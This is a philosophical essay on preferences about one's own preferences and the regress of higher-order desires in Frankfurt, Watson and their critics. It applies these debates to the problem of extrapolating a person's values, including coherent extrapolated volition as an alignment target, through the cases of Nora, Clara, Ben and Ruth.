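# Regress and Conflict Among Preferences About How Our Values Should Change

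## Preferences about one's own preferences, and what it means to extrapolate values

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker may wish to stop craving cigarettes, and a new parent may hope to care less about work. People also have views about how their values should change over time. Some want good arguments to move them, while others want to keep their faith or loyalties whatever arguments they meet. Philosophers have written about such attitudes mostly in work on free will and the nature of value. AI researchers took up the subject when they began to ask what a very capable system should do on people's behalf.

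Anyone who tries to work out what a person would value after reflection has to decide which of that person's wishes should guide the reflection. These wishes often conflict, and on many questions the person has none. The person can also question whichever wish is chosen.

### Levels of preference

An object-level preference is about the world or one's own actions, such as wanting a cigarette or wanting to finish a report by Friday. A meta-preference is about preferences. Some meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when a smoker wishes he didn't want to smoke. Others are about how strongly a preference should count. Someone choosing between two jobs may decide to give prestige less weight because she thinks it matters to her more than it should, yet be content to go on caring about it. Still others are about how preferences should change, as when a religious believer wants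 to keep her faith. These are often conditional, so a campaigner may want to abandon her cause only if it turns out to do harm.

The order, or level, of a preference is the number of steps it stands above the object level, and philosophers usually count from one. The smoker's craving is first-order, and his wish to be rid of it is second-order. If he wishes he cared less about getting rid of the craving, that wish is third-order. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), wrote of "second-order desires" and saw no theoretical limit to how far the series could go. Order depends on what a preference is about, not on its strength. A person can also have a second-order preference without having the first-order one it concerns. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients,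 but has no wish to take it.

To extrapolate someone's values is to work out what that person would value after some specified change, such as learning more or reflecting longer. People often do this for each other. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, gives a simple example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The helper brings lemonade because the friend would have asked for it had he known what was in the refrigerator.

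An idealization procedure is the change that an extrapolation assumes: what the person learns, in what order, for how long and under what rules. "Sleep on it" is a modest example. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad can imagine what they would think of the move after a month of living there, or after a month of talking with people who tried it and came home. Both procedures are sensible, but they may give different answers.

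### Why look past what people want now

The plainest reason is that people get facts wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of why handing over box A would not really help:

- Fred would be happier on opening box B.
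- Fred would look back on choosing box A with regret.
- What Fred wanted all along was the box with the diamond, whichever that was.
- Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

These all agree for Fred and the boxes, but they can disagree elsewhere. A man who takes up gambling and ends up loving it has no regrets, but that hardly shows that he wanted to gamble before he started.

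Weakness of will is another reason. A woman with a bad tooth keeps cancelling her dentist appointment because each morning she is too afraid to go. She has all the facts, and whenever she is calm she would want herself to go. Most people would say that a friend who drives her there is doing what she wants.

Some people's preferences are inconsistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no ranking of the toppings matches all three preferences. One of the entry's suggestions is to work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains the circularity, the entry recommends something simpler, such as letting people pick their own toppings.

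Finally, people have desires they wish they didn't have. In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts others and somebody has to stop him. His real motive is hatred, and the reason he gives is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's "volition", his word for what a person wants in the sense that a helper should care about.

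Fred's aim stays the same in the box case, and only his information changes. The murder case requires somebody to side with one part of Fred against another, based partly on Fred's own wish about what sort of person to be. Yudkowsky measures such steps by "distance", which is roughly how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. The diamond case involves a short distance, and the change of heart about Steve a medium one. At long distance, present-day Fred would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Between friends, Yudkowsky would usually allow only short distances, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands.

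### Idealizing subjectivism and coherent extrapolated volition

Some philosophers go further and define value in terms of extrapolation. According to idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable for a person if, and because, a suitably idealized version of that person would value it. A believer in objective values could agree that a fully informed person would come to see what is good, but the idealizing subjectivist holds that the informed person's valuing is what makes the thing good for that person. The view allows people to be wrong about what is valuable for them, since what they want today can differ from what their idealized selves would want, without positing values that exist apart from anyone's attitudes. Critics object to the word "suitably" because the definition does not specify a procedure for idealizing.

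An entry on the forum LessWrong describes a closely related idea, "extrapolated volition", and lists its antecedents, which include the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton and the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's particular judgments and general principles fit together and reflection prompts no further revision. In the LessWrong version, the extrapolation starts from the person as they actually are, so a pill that gave someone a desire to kill would not make killing right.

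Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI system should aim at. The system would work out what human beings would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were closer to the people they would like to be. It would then act where those wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, so the system should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave that choice alone. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could replace with something else entirely.

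This proposal relies heavily on meta-preferences. A wish to be a different sort of person is already a second-order preference, and Yudkowsky also wants people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The system would have to determine whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before determining what his volition favors.

### Nora's grudge

Nora's colleague has presented her analysis to the director as his own. She wants to get even with him, but she also wants peace at work. When she catches herself imagining her revenge, she wishes she did not want it. But she suspects she has this wish only because her parents taught her to suppress her anger.

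Nora's desires for revenge and for peace are object-level preferences, and her wish not to want revenge is second-order. Her suspicion is a belief about where one of her preferences came from, not itself a preference. If it leads her to want the second-order wish to fade or to count for less, that new desire is a third-order preference.

She may have a point. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) considers a person whose upbringing has left him averse to divorce in all cases, even though he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage. People often express such attitudes in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. Because only upbringing supports these attitudes, Watson still classes them with hunger and lust, as desires that persist whatever the person judges to be good. So Nora could be right about her parents without having discredited the wish, if she would defend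 it today.

Trying to say what Nora would value on reflection raises three problems, which are easy to run together.

One problem is regress. Nora judges a desire when she wishes she did not want revenge, and she questions that judgment when she suspects the wish. She could go further and wonder whether she came up with the suspicion only because it would let her take revenge with a clear conscience. She can evaluate each new view of her desires in the same way, so none of them seems to be final.

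Preferences can conflict without any regress to higher levels. Nora's desires for revenge and for peace conflict at the object level. Her desire for revenge also conflicts with her wish to be without it, which is a conflict between levels. Her second-order wishes may conflict with each other too, if she wants to be forgiving but also wants to be someone who minds when people take advantage of her. Frankfurt saw as much room for ambivalence and self-deception among second-order desires as among first-order ones. Always following the higher level would therefore not settle Nora's case, even if someone could show that higher levels should take priority. Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction in what a person would want "muddle". Nora would be muddled in this sense if she would regret her revenge after taking it and resent her restraint after holding back.

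A person's preferences about her own preferences can also be incomplete. Nora has never considered whether she would want to let the grudge go if the colleague apologized only in private, or whether her opinion after ten years in another job should count for more than her opinion after a quiet weekend. There may be no fact about her that already settles these questions. Having no view is different from being indifferent. An indifferent person would happily let a coin decide, but Nora, if pressed, might find that she cared a great deal, and her answer could depend on how the question was put. Watson allows that a person's standpoint, meaning the values from which that person judges the world, need not be fully determinate, and that there may be things about which one "simply does not know what to do or say". Yudkowsky uses the term "spread" for a related difficulty, in which extrapolated wishes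 turn out differently depending on chance or on things nobody can predict.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If Nora declares that the questioning stops at the second level, she ends the regress, but her wish to be forgiving still conflicts with her wish to stand up for herself. If she instead wanted only peace and was glad to want it, she would have no conflict, but she could still ask whether her gladness was just the result of good training. Moving to higher levels probably also makes the incompleteness worse. Most people have some second-order preferences and fewer third-order ones, and it is hard to imagine anyone with settled opinions at the fifth. A method that resolves every disagreement by going up a level will eventually reach a level where the person has no preferences.

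### Three forms of the regress

The regress turns up in several parts of philosophy, and it is not quite the same problem in each.

In the philosophy of action, the regress concerns authority. Some of Nora's desires seem more truly her own than others, and philosophers call the relation that makes them so "identification". Frankfurt proposed, roughly, that a person identifies with a desire by wanting, at a higher level, to act on it. Watson objected that these higher-order attitudes are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Nora's wish not to want revenge is one more thing she wants. If that wish has authority over her desire for revenge because she approves of it at a third level, then her approval needs a source of authority too. More self-knowledge would not obviously help her, since she could know all her desires, with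 their strengths and histories, and still not know which of them should guide her actions.

It is hard to choose a procedure for extrapolating someone's values. Nora could spend a month with an aunt who has forgiven worse, or with a therapist who encourages people to feel their anger. Suppose the month with the aunt would leave her ready to forgive, and the month with the therapist would leave her ready to fight. Asking which she would prefer on reflection raises the same problem, because that reflection has to follow some procedure too. Yudkowsky accepts the point for his own proposal: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." The designers have to supply a first method that is good enough to find out what better method people would want, and he grants that different acceptable first methods might lead to different final ones. Pamela Robinson's *The AI-design regress* (2025) describes a similar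 pattern among designers of AI systems. When people disagree about what a system should decide, the designers can turn to a method for handling disagreement, and then people disagree about the method.

Nora might also be sure that there is a right answer but not know what it is. Say she is 60 percent confident that she ought to let the matter go and 40 percent confident that she ought to get even. She also thinks that wrongly letting go would be three times as bad as wrongly getting even. If her rule is to act on the most likely view, she lets go. If her rule is to minimize the expected badness of a mistake, she compares 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for letting go with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for getting even, and gets even. She may well be unsure which rule is correct. Then she needs another rule for choosing under that uncertainty, and she can be unsure about that one too.

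*Should You Look Before You Leap*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, calls this the "Guidance Regress Problem". In the essay, an adviser called Tim responds to doubts about his meta-rule by offering a meta-meta-rule. The two rules may prescribe different things, and the person who came for advice wants to know which to follow. Tim is in trouble whether he picks the lower rule, the higher one, both, or neither.

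## The regress of higher-order desires

An ordinary thief and a kleptomaniac both want to steal and do, but only the kleptomaniac seems to be at the mercy of his desire. A. J. Ayer thought the difference lay in deliberation, because the kleptomaniac would steal no matter what he resolved to do. In the anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) presents Frankfurt's theory of higher-order desires as a development of this idea. The regress argument began as an objection to that theory.

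### Persons, wantons and addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves someone to act. If a man wants both to get up and to go back to sleep, and he stays in bed, the desire to sleep was his will. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will. The physician who wanted to feel an addict's craving had no such volition, because he hoped the craving would never lead him to take the drug.

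Frankfurt calls a being with second-order volitions a person, and a being that has desires but no such volitions a "wanton". He counts very young children and all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, and perhaps some adults. A wanton may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same physical addiction, both of whom always give in. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. By taking that side, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own. He can therefore sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, although the craving is literally his. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires, but he does not care which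 one prevails and so cannot lose the struggle.

Frankfurt then adds an addict who is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded. This man's will is not free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for doing so, because the craving is also the desire he wants to act on. He and the unwilling addict have the same craving and take the same drug, but they differ in their attitudes to the craving.

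According to Frankfurt, second-order attitudes need not be moral, and a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. If even a second-order whim can make a desire someone's own, it is natural to ask why it can.

### Watson's objection

Watson asked in 1975 whether someone could be a wanton about second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict also admires reckless musicians and half wants his appetites to rule him. He now has two second-order desires in conflict, and he may not care which of them wins. He would then be in the same position as the wanton addict, one level up. The argument goes roughly like this:

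1. A first-order desire does not speak for a person merely because the person has it, as the unwilling addict's craving shows.
2. When a first-order desire does speak for the person, it does so because a second-order desire backs it.
3. A second-order desire is also a desire, so merely having it is not enough for it to speak for the person.
4. It therefore needs backing from a third-order desire, which needs backing in turn, and no order is the last.

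If this is right, no desire ever gets the authority that Frankfurt wanted to explain.

Frankfurt saw the danger in this regress. He thought that someone who kept refusing to identify with any desire until he had formed a higher one would be on the way to destroying himself as a person. Usually common sense or "a saving fatigue" prevents this. But Frankfurt also held that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to have that second-order volition, the man can reply that the question does not arise, because he has decided that there is nothing left to ask, not because he is indifferent. Frankfurt did not think it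 mattered much whether the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires or simply makes questions about them pointless.

Watson called this way of ending the regress arbitrary. If a "decisive commitment" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, it does not explain why the desire he stopped at has a special relation to him. If it means something more, then the commitment explains that relation, and the order of the desire does not. The commitment could then just as well be to a course of action, as Watson thought it usually is. A woman offered a job normally asks whether the job is worth taking, not which of her desires she would like to be moved by. Once she decides to take it, the same reasons lead her to want her desire for the job to prevail. This second-order volition follows from her decision and does not give it authority.

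Adrian Piper adds in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains open. If the matter is unresolved, a discerning observer will still have questions, and a desire gains no authority from being the point at which someone ran out of stamina for self-examination. Norris (2010) similarly finds the "resounds" reply makeshift in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*.

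Frankfurt has a point, since a man with no doubts about wanting to concentrate doesn't need to invent any. But a contented cult member may have no doubts either. Decisiveness shows how settled someone is, and a person can be settled for bad reasons or for none. Frankfurt later called his talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure" (Peeters 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*) and then revised it more than once.

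### How much the regress proves

Suppose a desire has authority only if a desire one level up endorses it and has authority itself. If Nora's desires stop at the third order, nothing endorses her third-order desire, so it has no authority, and neither do her second-order and first-order desires. If her desires went on forever, the rule would be consistent with all of them having authority but also with none of them having it, and nothing in the series would settle which is true. So the rule fails to give Nora's desires authority whether or not the series is infinite.

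This is why pointing out that people rarely have third-order desires does not help much. Eleonore Stump argues in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) that the levels stop at two or three. In her revision of Frankfurt's theory, a second-order volition comes from reasoning, good or bad, about whether a first-order desire is worth acting on. Someone who asks whether to have that volition repeats the same reasoning, so the third-order volition normally collapses into the second-order one.

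Stump allows an exception. A man raised as a Southern Baptist leaves the religion and joins a sailing club where people drink beer after races. He no longer sees any harm in beer, but he still feels guilty and catches himself wishing he wanted to abstain. His desire to be rid of this leftover wish is a third-order desire, and it lasts only until his habits catch up with his opinions. If he went back to his old convictions, he would not need a fourth-order desire, because he would have changed his mind about drinking.

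The case describes well what Nora might go through if she concluded that her parents were wrong about anger. But Stump's general argument assumes that a desire is good to have exactly when its object is good to pursue, and the physician who wanted a craving for a drug he had no wish to take is a counterexample. The two can also differ at higher levels. A woman may be right to want to be less envious and still have reason to want that wish to trouble her less, because constant self-improvement is making her miserable. Even if Stump is right about the number of levels, she has to explain what gives the top level its authority. She answers that a second-order desire already expresses the person's reasoning and so needs no further desire to support it.

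A defender of Frankfurt might say instead that an endless series is harmless as long as nobody has to work through it. Some endless series are harmless. For example, if it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that are themselves the fault in a theory from those that reveal some other fault. Anna-Sofia Maurin, in *Infinite Regress Arguments* (2013), adopts, with qualifications, Ingvar Johansson's test that a regress is vicious if the definition of what comes first depends on what comes later.

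A similar test works for authority. If a decisive commitment generates endless confirming desires, they all depend on the commitment, and the series is harmless. In Watson's argument, each desire instead depends on the one above it for authority. This is like a man who can pay his debt only by borrowing from a neighbor, who must borrow from another neighbor, and so on. The debt can't be paid unless someone already has money. Confirming desires may well follow once a commitment has authority, but they cannot give it that authority.

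The weakest step is therefore the assumption that only a higher-order desire can give a desire its authority. Peeters points out that "higher" has two meanings here. A second-order desire is higher in the sense that it is about another desire, but it does not follow that it has more authority, so authority might come from something other than a desire. According to one family of views described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, higher-order attitudes get their authority from the practical reasoning that supports them. In Watson's own theory, authority comes from a person's values.

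Such proposals face what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the "Ab Initio Problem". If a person cannot reflectively endorse the source of their authority, self-government seems to begin with something that is not self-governed. This objection is probably too demanding. A club's founders can elect new members even though nobody elected the founders. An unendorsed starting point is a problem only if nothing recommends it over the alternatives. Watson's argument shows that adding more desires of the same kind will not help, but it does not show that every possible starting point has this problem.

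### Implanted desires

Suppose a hypnotist gives the unwilling addict a second-order desire to be controlled by his craving, and removes his wish to resist it. On Frankfurt's account, he becomes a willing addict and the craving becomes his own. Most people would say the hypnotist has harmed him further.

The objection about the hypnotist often appears alongside the regress, but answering one does not answer the other. A skilled enough hypnotist could make the man approve of his desires at every level he is able to reach and convince him that no question remains. No endorsement would then be missing, but the objection to what the hypnotist did would be as strong as before. A woman whose desires nobody has tampered with can still ask why her second-order desires should count for more than her first-order ones.

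Watson illustrated the point with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose conditioned citizens might well have second-order volitions that govern what they do. He thought indoctrination needed a different treatment from compulsion, and he admitted in a footnote that the problem applied equally to his own 1975 theory, because an indoctrinator can implant values as well as desires.

Frankfurt was willing to ignore how a desire arose. He imagined that someone had deliberately addicted the willing addict, and held that the addict and this other person might both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. But the other person in this example implanted only the craving, and the case is harder if he also implanted the addict's approval of it.

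Stump denies that anyone could do this. If the manipulator plants a thought only now and then, the victim will use their own reasoning to accept or reject it, so any volition that results is the victim's. If he plants thoughts continuously, the victim is no longer a person but a puppet. The reply works best against isolated thoughts. Years of indoctrination can change what a person finds convincing, and then the reasoning they would use to reject an implanted idea is also a product of the indoctrination.

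Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy. Hyun instead holds that a person's values are authentic only if their history is free of coercion and manipulation. But it is hard to say what counts as manipulation. Nora's parents taught her to suppress her anger, but parents also teach their children to share. A woman whose father bullied her into practicing the piano may resent how she came to love it and still be glad that she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such cases as a difficulty for John Christman's similar historical theory.

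### Whose desire it is, and which desire to follow

Frankfurt and Watson wanted to know when an action is a person's own, mainly because freedom and responsibility seem to depend on it. But someone trying to extrapolate Nora's values needs to know which of her desires should guide the extrapolation, and a desire can be a person's own and still be a poor guide. Suppose the willing addict welcomes his craving only because he wrongly believes that the drug makes him a better songwriter. He identifies with the craving and may be responsible for acting on it, but a helper who wanted to know what he would value if he knew the facts would not assume that he would still welcome it.

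A desire that someone disowns can also be worth consulting. Nora might learn from her anger that she has let this colleague take advantage of her for years, and an extrapolation that threw out everything she disowned would lose that insight. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* draws a related distinction within the theory of autonomy, between desires that happen to be a person's own and those she would need to have to be autonomous.

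In one way, the regress is a harder problem for the extrapolator than for Nora. When she tires of examining her motives, she can make a decision, and it is hers even if she could not defend stopping there. Someone acting on her behalf cannot appeal to her fatigue. He needs a reason to treat her wish not to want revenge as final despite her suspicion of it. Piper argues that merely having a desire never supplies such a reason, since a person's most urgent desire might be to spend the evenings howling at the moon. She makes the same objection to Watson's theory, because calling a life defensible does not make it so.

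An idealizing subjectivist could accept the howling, provided the desire for it survived suitable reflection. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines value similarly and asks, among other things, what attitude valuing is and which conditions are ideal for it. Watson's regress bears on the first question, and someone who had answered it completely would still have to choose the conditions.

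In another way the extrapolator's job is easier, because he does not always need to know which desire takes priority. If Nora's second-order wish and her considered view of that wish both favored letting the grudge go, their order of priority would not matter. He can also address part of the worry about implanted desires by asking what Nora would want if she understood exactly how her parents had trained her. If she would keep the wish, its origin is a weak reason to discount it, unless the training also shaped how she would judge that information.

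## Proposed stopping points inside the person

Since further desires cannot give a desire its authority, philosophers have looked for something else in the person that can. Some proposed a different attitude, such as a judgment or a policy. Others proposed a fact about the person's overall state of mind or about her past. The cases of three people make these proposals easier to compare.

Clara spent two years in a community whose leaders kept members short of sleep and rewarded them for breaking with their relatives. She now wants to give the community her savings, is glad to want this, and has no doubts at any level.

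Ben wants to look after his ailing father, but he also wants to take up a place in an orchestra abroad. He would like to be both a son who stays and a musician who goes. After years of thought, he is no closer to either.

Ruth has worked nights as a nurse for eight years. She used to wonder whether she still wanted the job. Now she is too tired to ask, and she goes in every evening without resistance.

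### Wholeheartedness and satisfaction

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared ending reflection with ending a calculation. Someone who adds up a column of figures could always check the sum again, but she may reasonably stop once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, as Peeters explains, a person may stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict among her evaluations and expects none if she continues. She then decides in favor of a desire, which makes it fully her own. The decision needs no further support because, as far as she can tell, more evaluation would lead to the same answer.

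This account improves on Frankfurt's earlier talk of decisive commitment because it gives a reason for stopping. It also handles Ruth well, since she has stopped only as a bookkeeper does who goes home without checking the total. Ben can't stop yet because his results disagree. Clara is the difficult case. Her results agree every time, but so do those of someone who learned the wrong multiplication table. In arithmetic, another person could point out the correct total, but Frankfurt offers no counterpart to a correct total for desires.

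Ben could become wholehearted by siding with one desire and treating the other as not really his own. David Velleman doubted that this is healthy. He discussed Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, and suggested that the man became ill from trying to disown his hatred rather than from his ambivalence. Velleman thought Frankfurt was prescribing the same thing. Frankfurt replied that repression makes a desire unconscious, whereas a person can refuse to identify with a desire and remain fully aware of it. That is a fair answer about repression, but it does not show that Ben ought to take sides, since being torn may be an accurate response to two things that are both worth having.

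By 1992 Frankfurt had come to think that his account of identification still allowed the regress. In *The Faintest Passion* he explained identification through satisfaction, which he defined as a state of the whole psychic system in which the person has no tendency to alter its condition. A satisfied person need not approve of her desires or believe anything about them. Satisfaction avoids the regress because it is the absence of a tendency to change, not a further attitude that she would also have to be satisfied with.

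Ruth seems to be satisfied in this sense, which is a problem for Frankfurt's account. Velleman pointed out that depression and boredom can also leave a person with no inclination to change. Frankfurt tried to exclude some of these cases by saying that the absence must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", so the person needs some reflective grasp of her own condition. Peeters asks how a mere absence could be reflective when Frankfurt explains reflection in terms of higher-order attitudes. If Ruth has to have thought about her condition, she probably fails the test, but then satisfaction depends partly on a person's thinking, which can be flawed.

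Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), are more permissive. In them he allows that people can consent to their desires "in weary resignation" and thereby make them their own. He is just as permissive about Clara, since he still sets aside how a desire arose and thinks that even blind chance could produce the inner harmony he calls freedom of the will. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a reappraisal of his theory, observes that critics who ask for the theory's normative foundations often miss his aim, to explain how people avoid being passive about what they care about.

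The lectures do distinguish accepting a desire from caring about its object, which helps with Ruth. A man may willingly act on an idle wish to flick away a crumb, yet not mind if the wish vanished. Caring about something includes wanting to keep wanting it and being disposed to refresh the desire if it fades. If Ruth's desire to go to work faded tomorrow, she might do nothing to revive it. In that case, she would be accepting her desire without caring about her job, and a helper would have little reason to protect the desire for her.

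For Frankfurt, justification finally rests on what a person cannot help caring about. He argues from a regress about importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so nobody can establish what is important without already knowing which differences are important. He concludes that anyone asking what to care about has to begin with the factual question of what they already care about. People do not need reasons for loving their children or their own lives, and these loves give them reasons for much else. In a footnote he leaves open whether the starting point should include what a person would care about if properly acquainted with it, and says his theory could easily accommodate this change.

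That small change would matter a great deal to Clara, who cannot help caring about the community and has forgotten what life outside it is like. Without that change, her inability to stop caring settles the matter. Jech (2009) makes a related objection in *Wholehearted Love*. Frankfurt presents wholeheartedness as something everyone has reason to want, but Jech argues that this holds only if people can learn from reason, or some other source of norms, which things are worth loving. Frankfurt's theory includes no such source.

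### Judgments and policies

Watson looked for authority in what a person judges worth doing. In his 1975 theory, a person's values and her beliefs about the facts together yield judgments about what to do all things considered, and these can differ from what she is most strongly moved to do. The regress ends because nobody can reject all her values at once. A woman can reject her ambition by appealing to her family, or reject both by appealing to her faith, but each time she relies on values she is not rejecting. Judgments, unlike cravings, can also be supported or challenged with reasons, so it would be a mistake to ask for a desire to support them.

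Piper thinks that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values. She adds in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that once a person has two independent sources of motivation, it is an open question which she identifies with. An accountant might sincerely judge that her career is the most worthwhile thing in her life, yet feel that she is herself only when gardening. Watson later conceded something similar, that people sometimes wholly embrace a course of action they do not think best.

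Watson's theory handles tiredness better than the appeal to satisfaction does. Michael Smith, who wrote for the same 1989 symposium as Lewis, quotes Michael Stocker on exhaustion, apathy and despair. A person in such a state may see "all the good to be won or saved" and still lack the desire to pursue it. Smith compares this to how fatigue can keep someone from drawing an obvious inference. If Ruth still judges that she ought to retrain as a midwife, her judgment represents where she stands, and her evening routine shows only how tired she is. But tiredness can also change what people think. If Ruth now believes that no job is better than any other, Watson's theory gives no basis for discounting that belief. The theory does not protect Clara either, because all her judgments support the community.

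Michael Bratman's proposal gives the role to policies. According to Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, a person endorses a desire on Bratman's view when three conditions hold:

- She has a policy of treating the desire as giving her reasons.
- This policy does not conflict with her other policies about which desires to treat that way.
- She does treat the desire as giving her reasons, or is prepared to.

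A recovering gambler may have a policy of giving his wish to bet no weight when he plans his weekend. Bratman thinks such policies represent where a person stands because they organize her thought and action over long periods, connecting what she does this year to what she planned last year. A passing wish, even a second-order one, does not do this. Such a policy needs no higher policy to support it as long as none of her other policies opposes it.

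Policies can settle choices that judgments may leave open. If Ben judges that staying and going would be equally good, Watson's theory gives him no further way to choose. He could still adopt a policy of putting his father first and live by it for years without believing that the orchestra mattered less. Policies also last through difficult periods. One that Ruth made when she was rested, such as never deciding about her career after a night shift, still holds when she is exhausted, but it would hold just as well if it were outdated.

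Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a dilemma for Bratman in *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own*. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as a reason while believing that it is no reason at all, they doubt that the policy makes the desire her own in any important sense. If she can't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to making the judgment Watson described. Ben's case suggests a partial answer. He believes that both his desires give him reasons, but his judgments leave open how much weight each will have, and his policy settles that. The dilemma has more force when policy and judgment conflict, as when a man goes on treating his father's approval as a reason long after concluding that it is worthless.

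### Attitudes that support themselves

Another way to end a regress is to find something that supports itself. Shemmer argues that anyone who thinks desires give reasons has to accept some self-support. Suppose a desire to play chess gave a woman a reason to play but no reason to keep the desire. If she had no other reason to keep it, she could rationally wish the desire away, and she would then lose her reason to play. Shemmer thinks a rational person cannot simply wish away a reason she knows she has. So a desire that gives her a reason to play must also give her a reason to keep it.

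Derek Parfit had used a similar link against such theories. He argued that if a desire could support itself, a fully informed desire for future pain would give someone a reason to keep that desire, which he thought clearly false. Shemmer replies that on Bratman's view a desire gives reasons only if the person endorses it, and that most people already have a policy of ignoring fleeting desires that would hurt them later. He accepts that a person without such a policy might have a reason to keep the desire for pain. One can also question his first step, since a man who wants to hear a song has some reason to put it on but does not seem irrational if he would be equally happy to lose interest.

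Keith Lehrer builds self-support into a single preference. In his theory, a person can prefer to have her whole structure of preferences, including this very preference. Because the preference covers itself, it needs no higher-level preference to support it. Self-support alone is too easy to achieve. Any rulebook could include a rule that makes every rule in the book binding, including itself, and Clara's teachers could have given her a preference of the same form. Lehrer therefore also requires that the person have her preferences because she prefers to have them. If the real explanation is her training, this added requirement excludes Clara, even if her preference covers itself. Ben has no such preference about his conflict until he comes to prefer one way of ordering his desires, and Ruth may have stopped having preferences about her preferences.

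Velleman's theory relies on a motive that nobody can question without using it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he looked for something in the mind that could do what people ordinarily say the agent does, which is to consider competing motives and side with some of them. He needed a motive other than the ones being considered, because the agent can always step back from those, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When the reasons favor visiting a friend, this desire strengthens the motive to visit. Someone who questions whether he should be moved by reasons is asking for a reason, so he is already acting on this desire.

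This may well be the strongest reply to the demand for more backing, but it settles very little. Ben wants to act for reasons, but he has good ones on both sides. Clara also acts for what she sees as reasons. The theory helps only with Ruth, because her exhaustion weakens the motive that Velleman equates with her agency. On his view, her drifting to work is less fully her own action.

Piper thinks an action has something in its favor if it fits the kind of person we aspire to be. Christine Korsgaard made this idea central to *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She defines a practical identity as a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother or a scientist. When the person has a desire, she asks whether she could act on it and still be that person. She can also question the identity itself. Korsgaard holds that the questions end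 with our identity as human beings, meaning creatures who need reasons to act and live. Someone who asks why she should value being human in this sense is still looking for a reason, so she is already acting as such a creature.

G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could find his life worth living as a man of honor who carries out the killings he has promised. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a sort of obligation, but thought he would give up the role if he reflected far enough. If she is right, her theory can help Clara more than most of the others can, because a community that treats its members as worthless outside it conflicts with the value Clara has to place on herself as a human being. Many critics doubt that valuing one's own humanity commits a person to anything so definite. The argument also allows both Ben's identity as a son and his identity as a musician, so it does not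 decide between them. And it requires Ruth to reflect in a way she has no energy for.

### How a desire arose

Clara passes most of these tests because they depend on what she is like now. On historical theories, her autonomy also depends on how she became that way. Gerald Dworkin, writing in the 1970s, held that autonomy requires a person to identify with her desires and to have "procedural independence". She lacks this independence if hypnosis, manipulation or coercive persuasion shaped the reflection by which she came to identify with them. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) instead requires that she did not resist the way a desire developed, and would not have resisted if she had attended to it. He also requires that nothing inhibit her self-reflection when she considers this, and that she be minimally rational and not deceiving herself.

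These conditions end the regress much as satisfaction does, by requiring that something be absent. Clara only needs to have been free of manipulation, without having to endorse that freedom at a higher level, but she was manipulated. Ruth's case is less clear, because years of broken sleep could count as inhibiting her reflection even though nobody was trying to control her.

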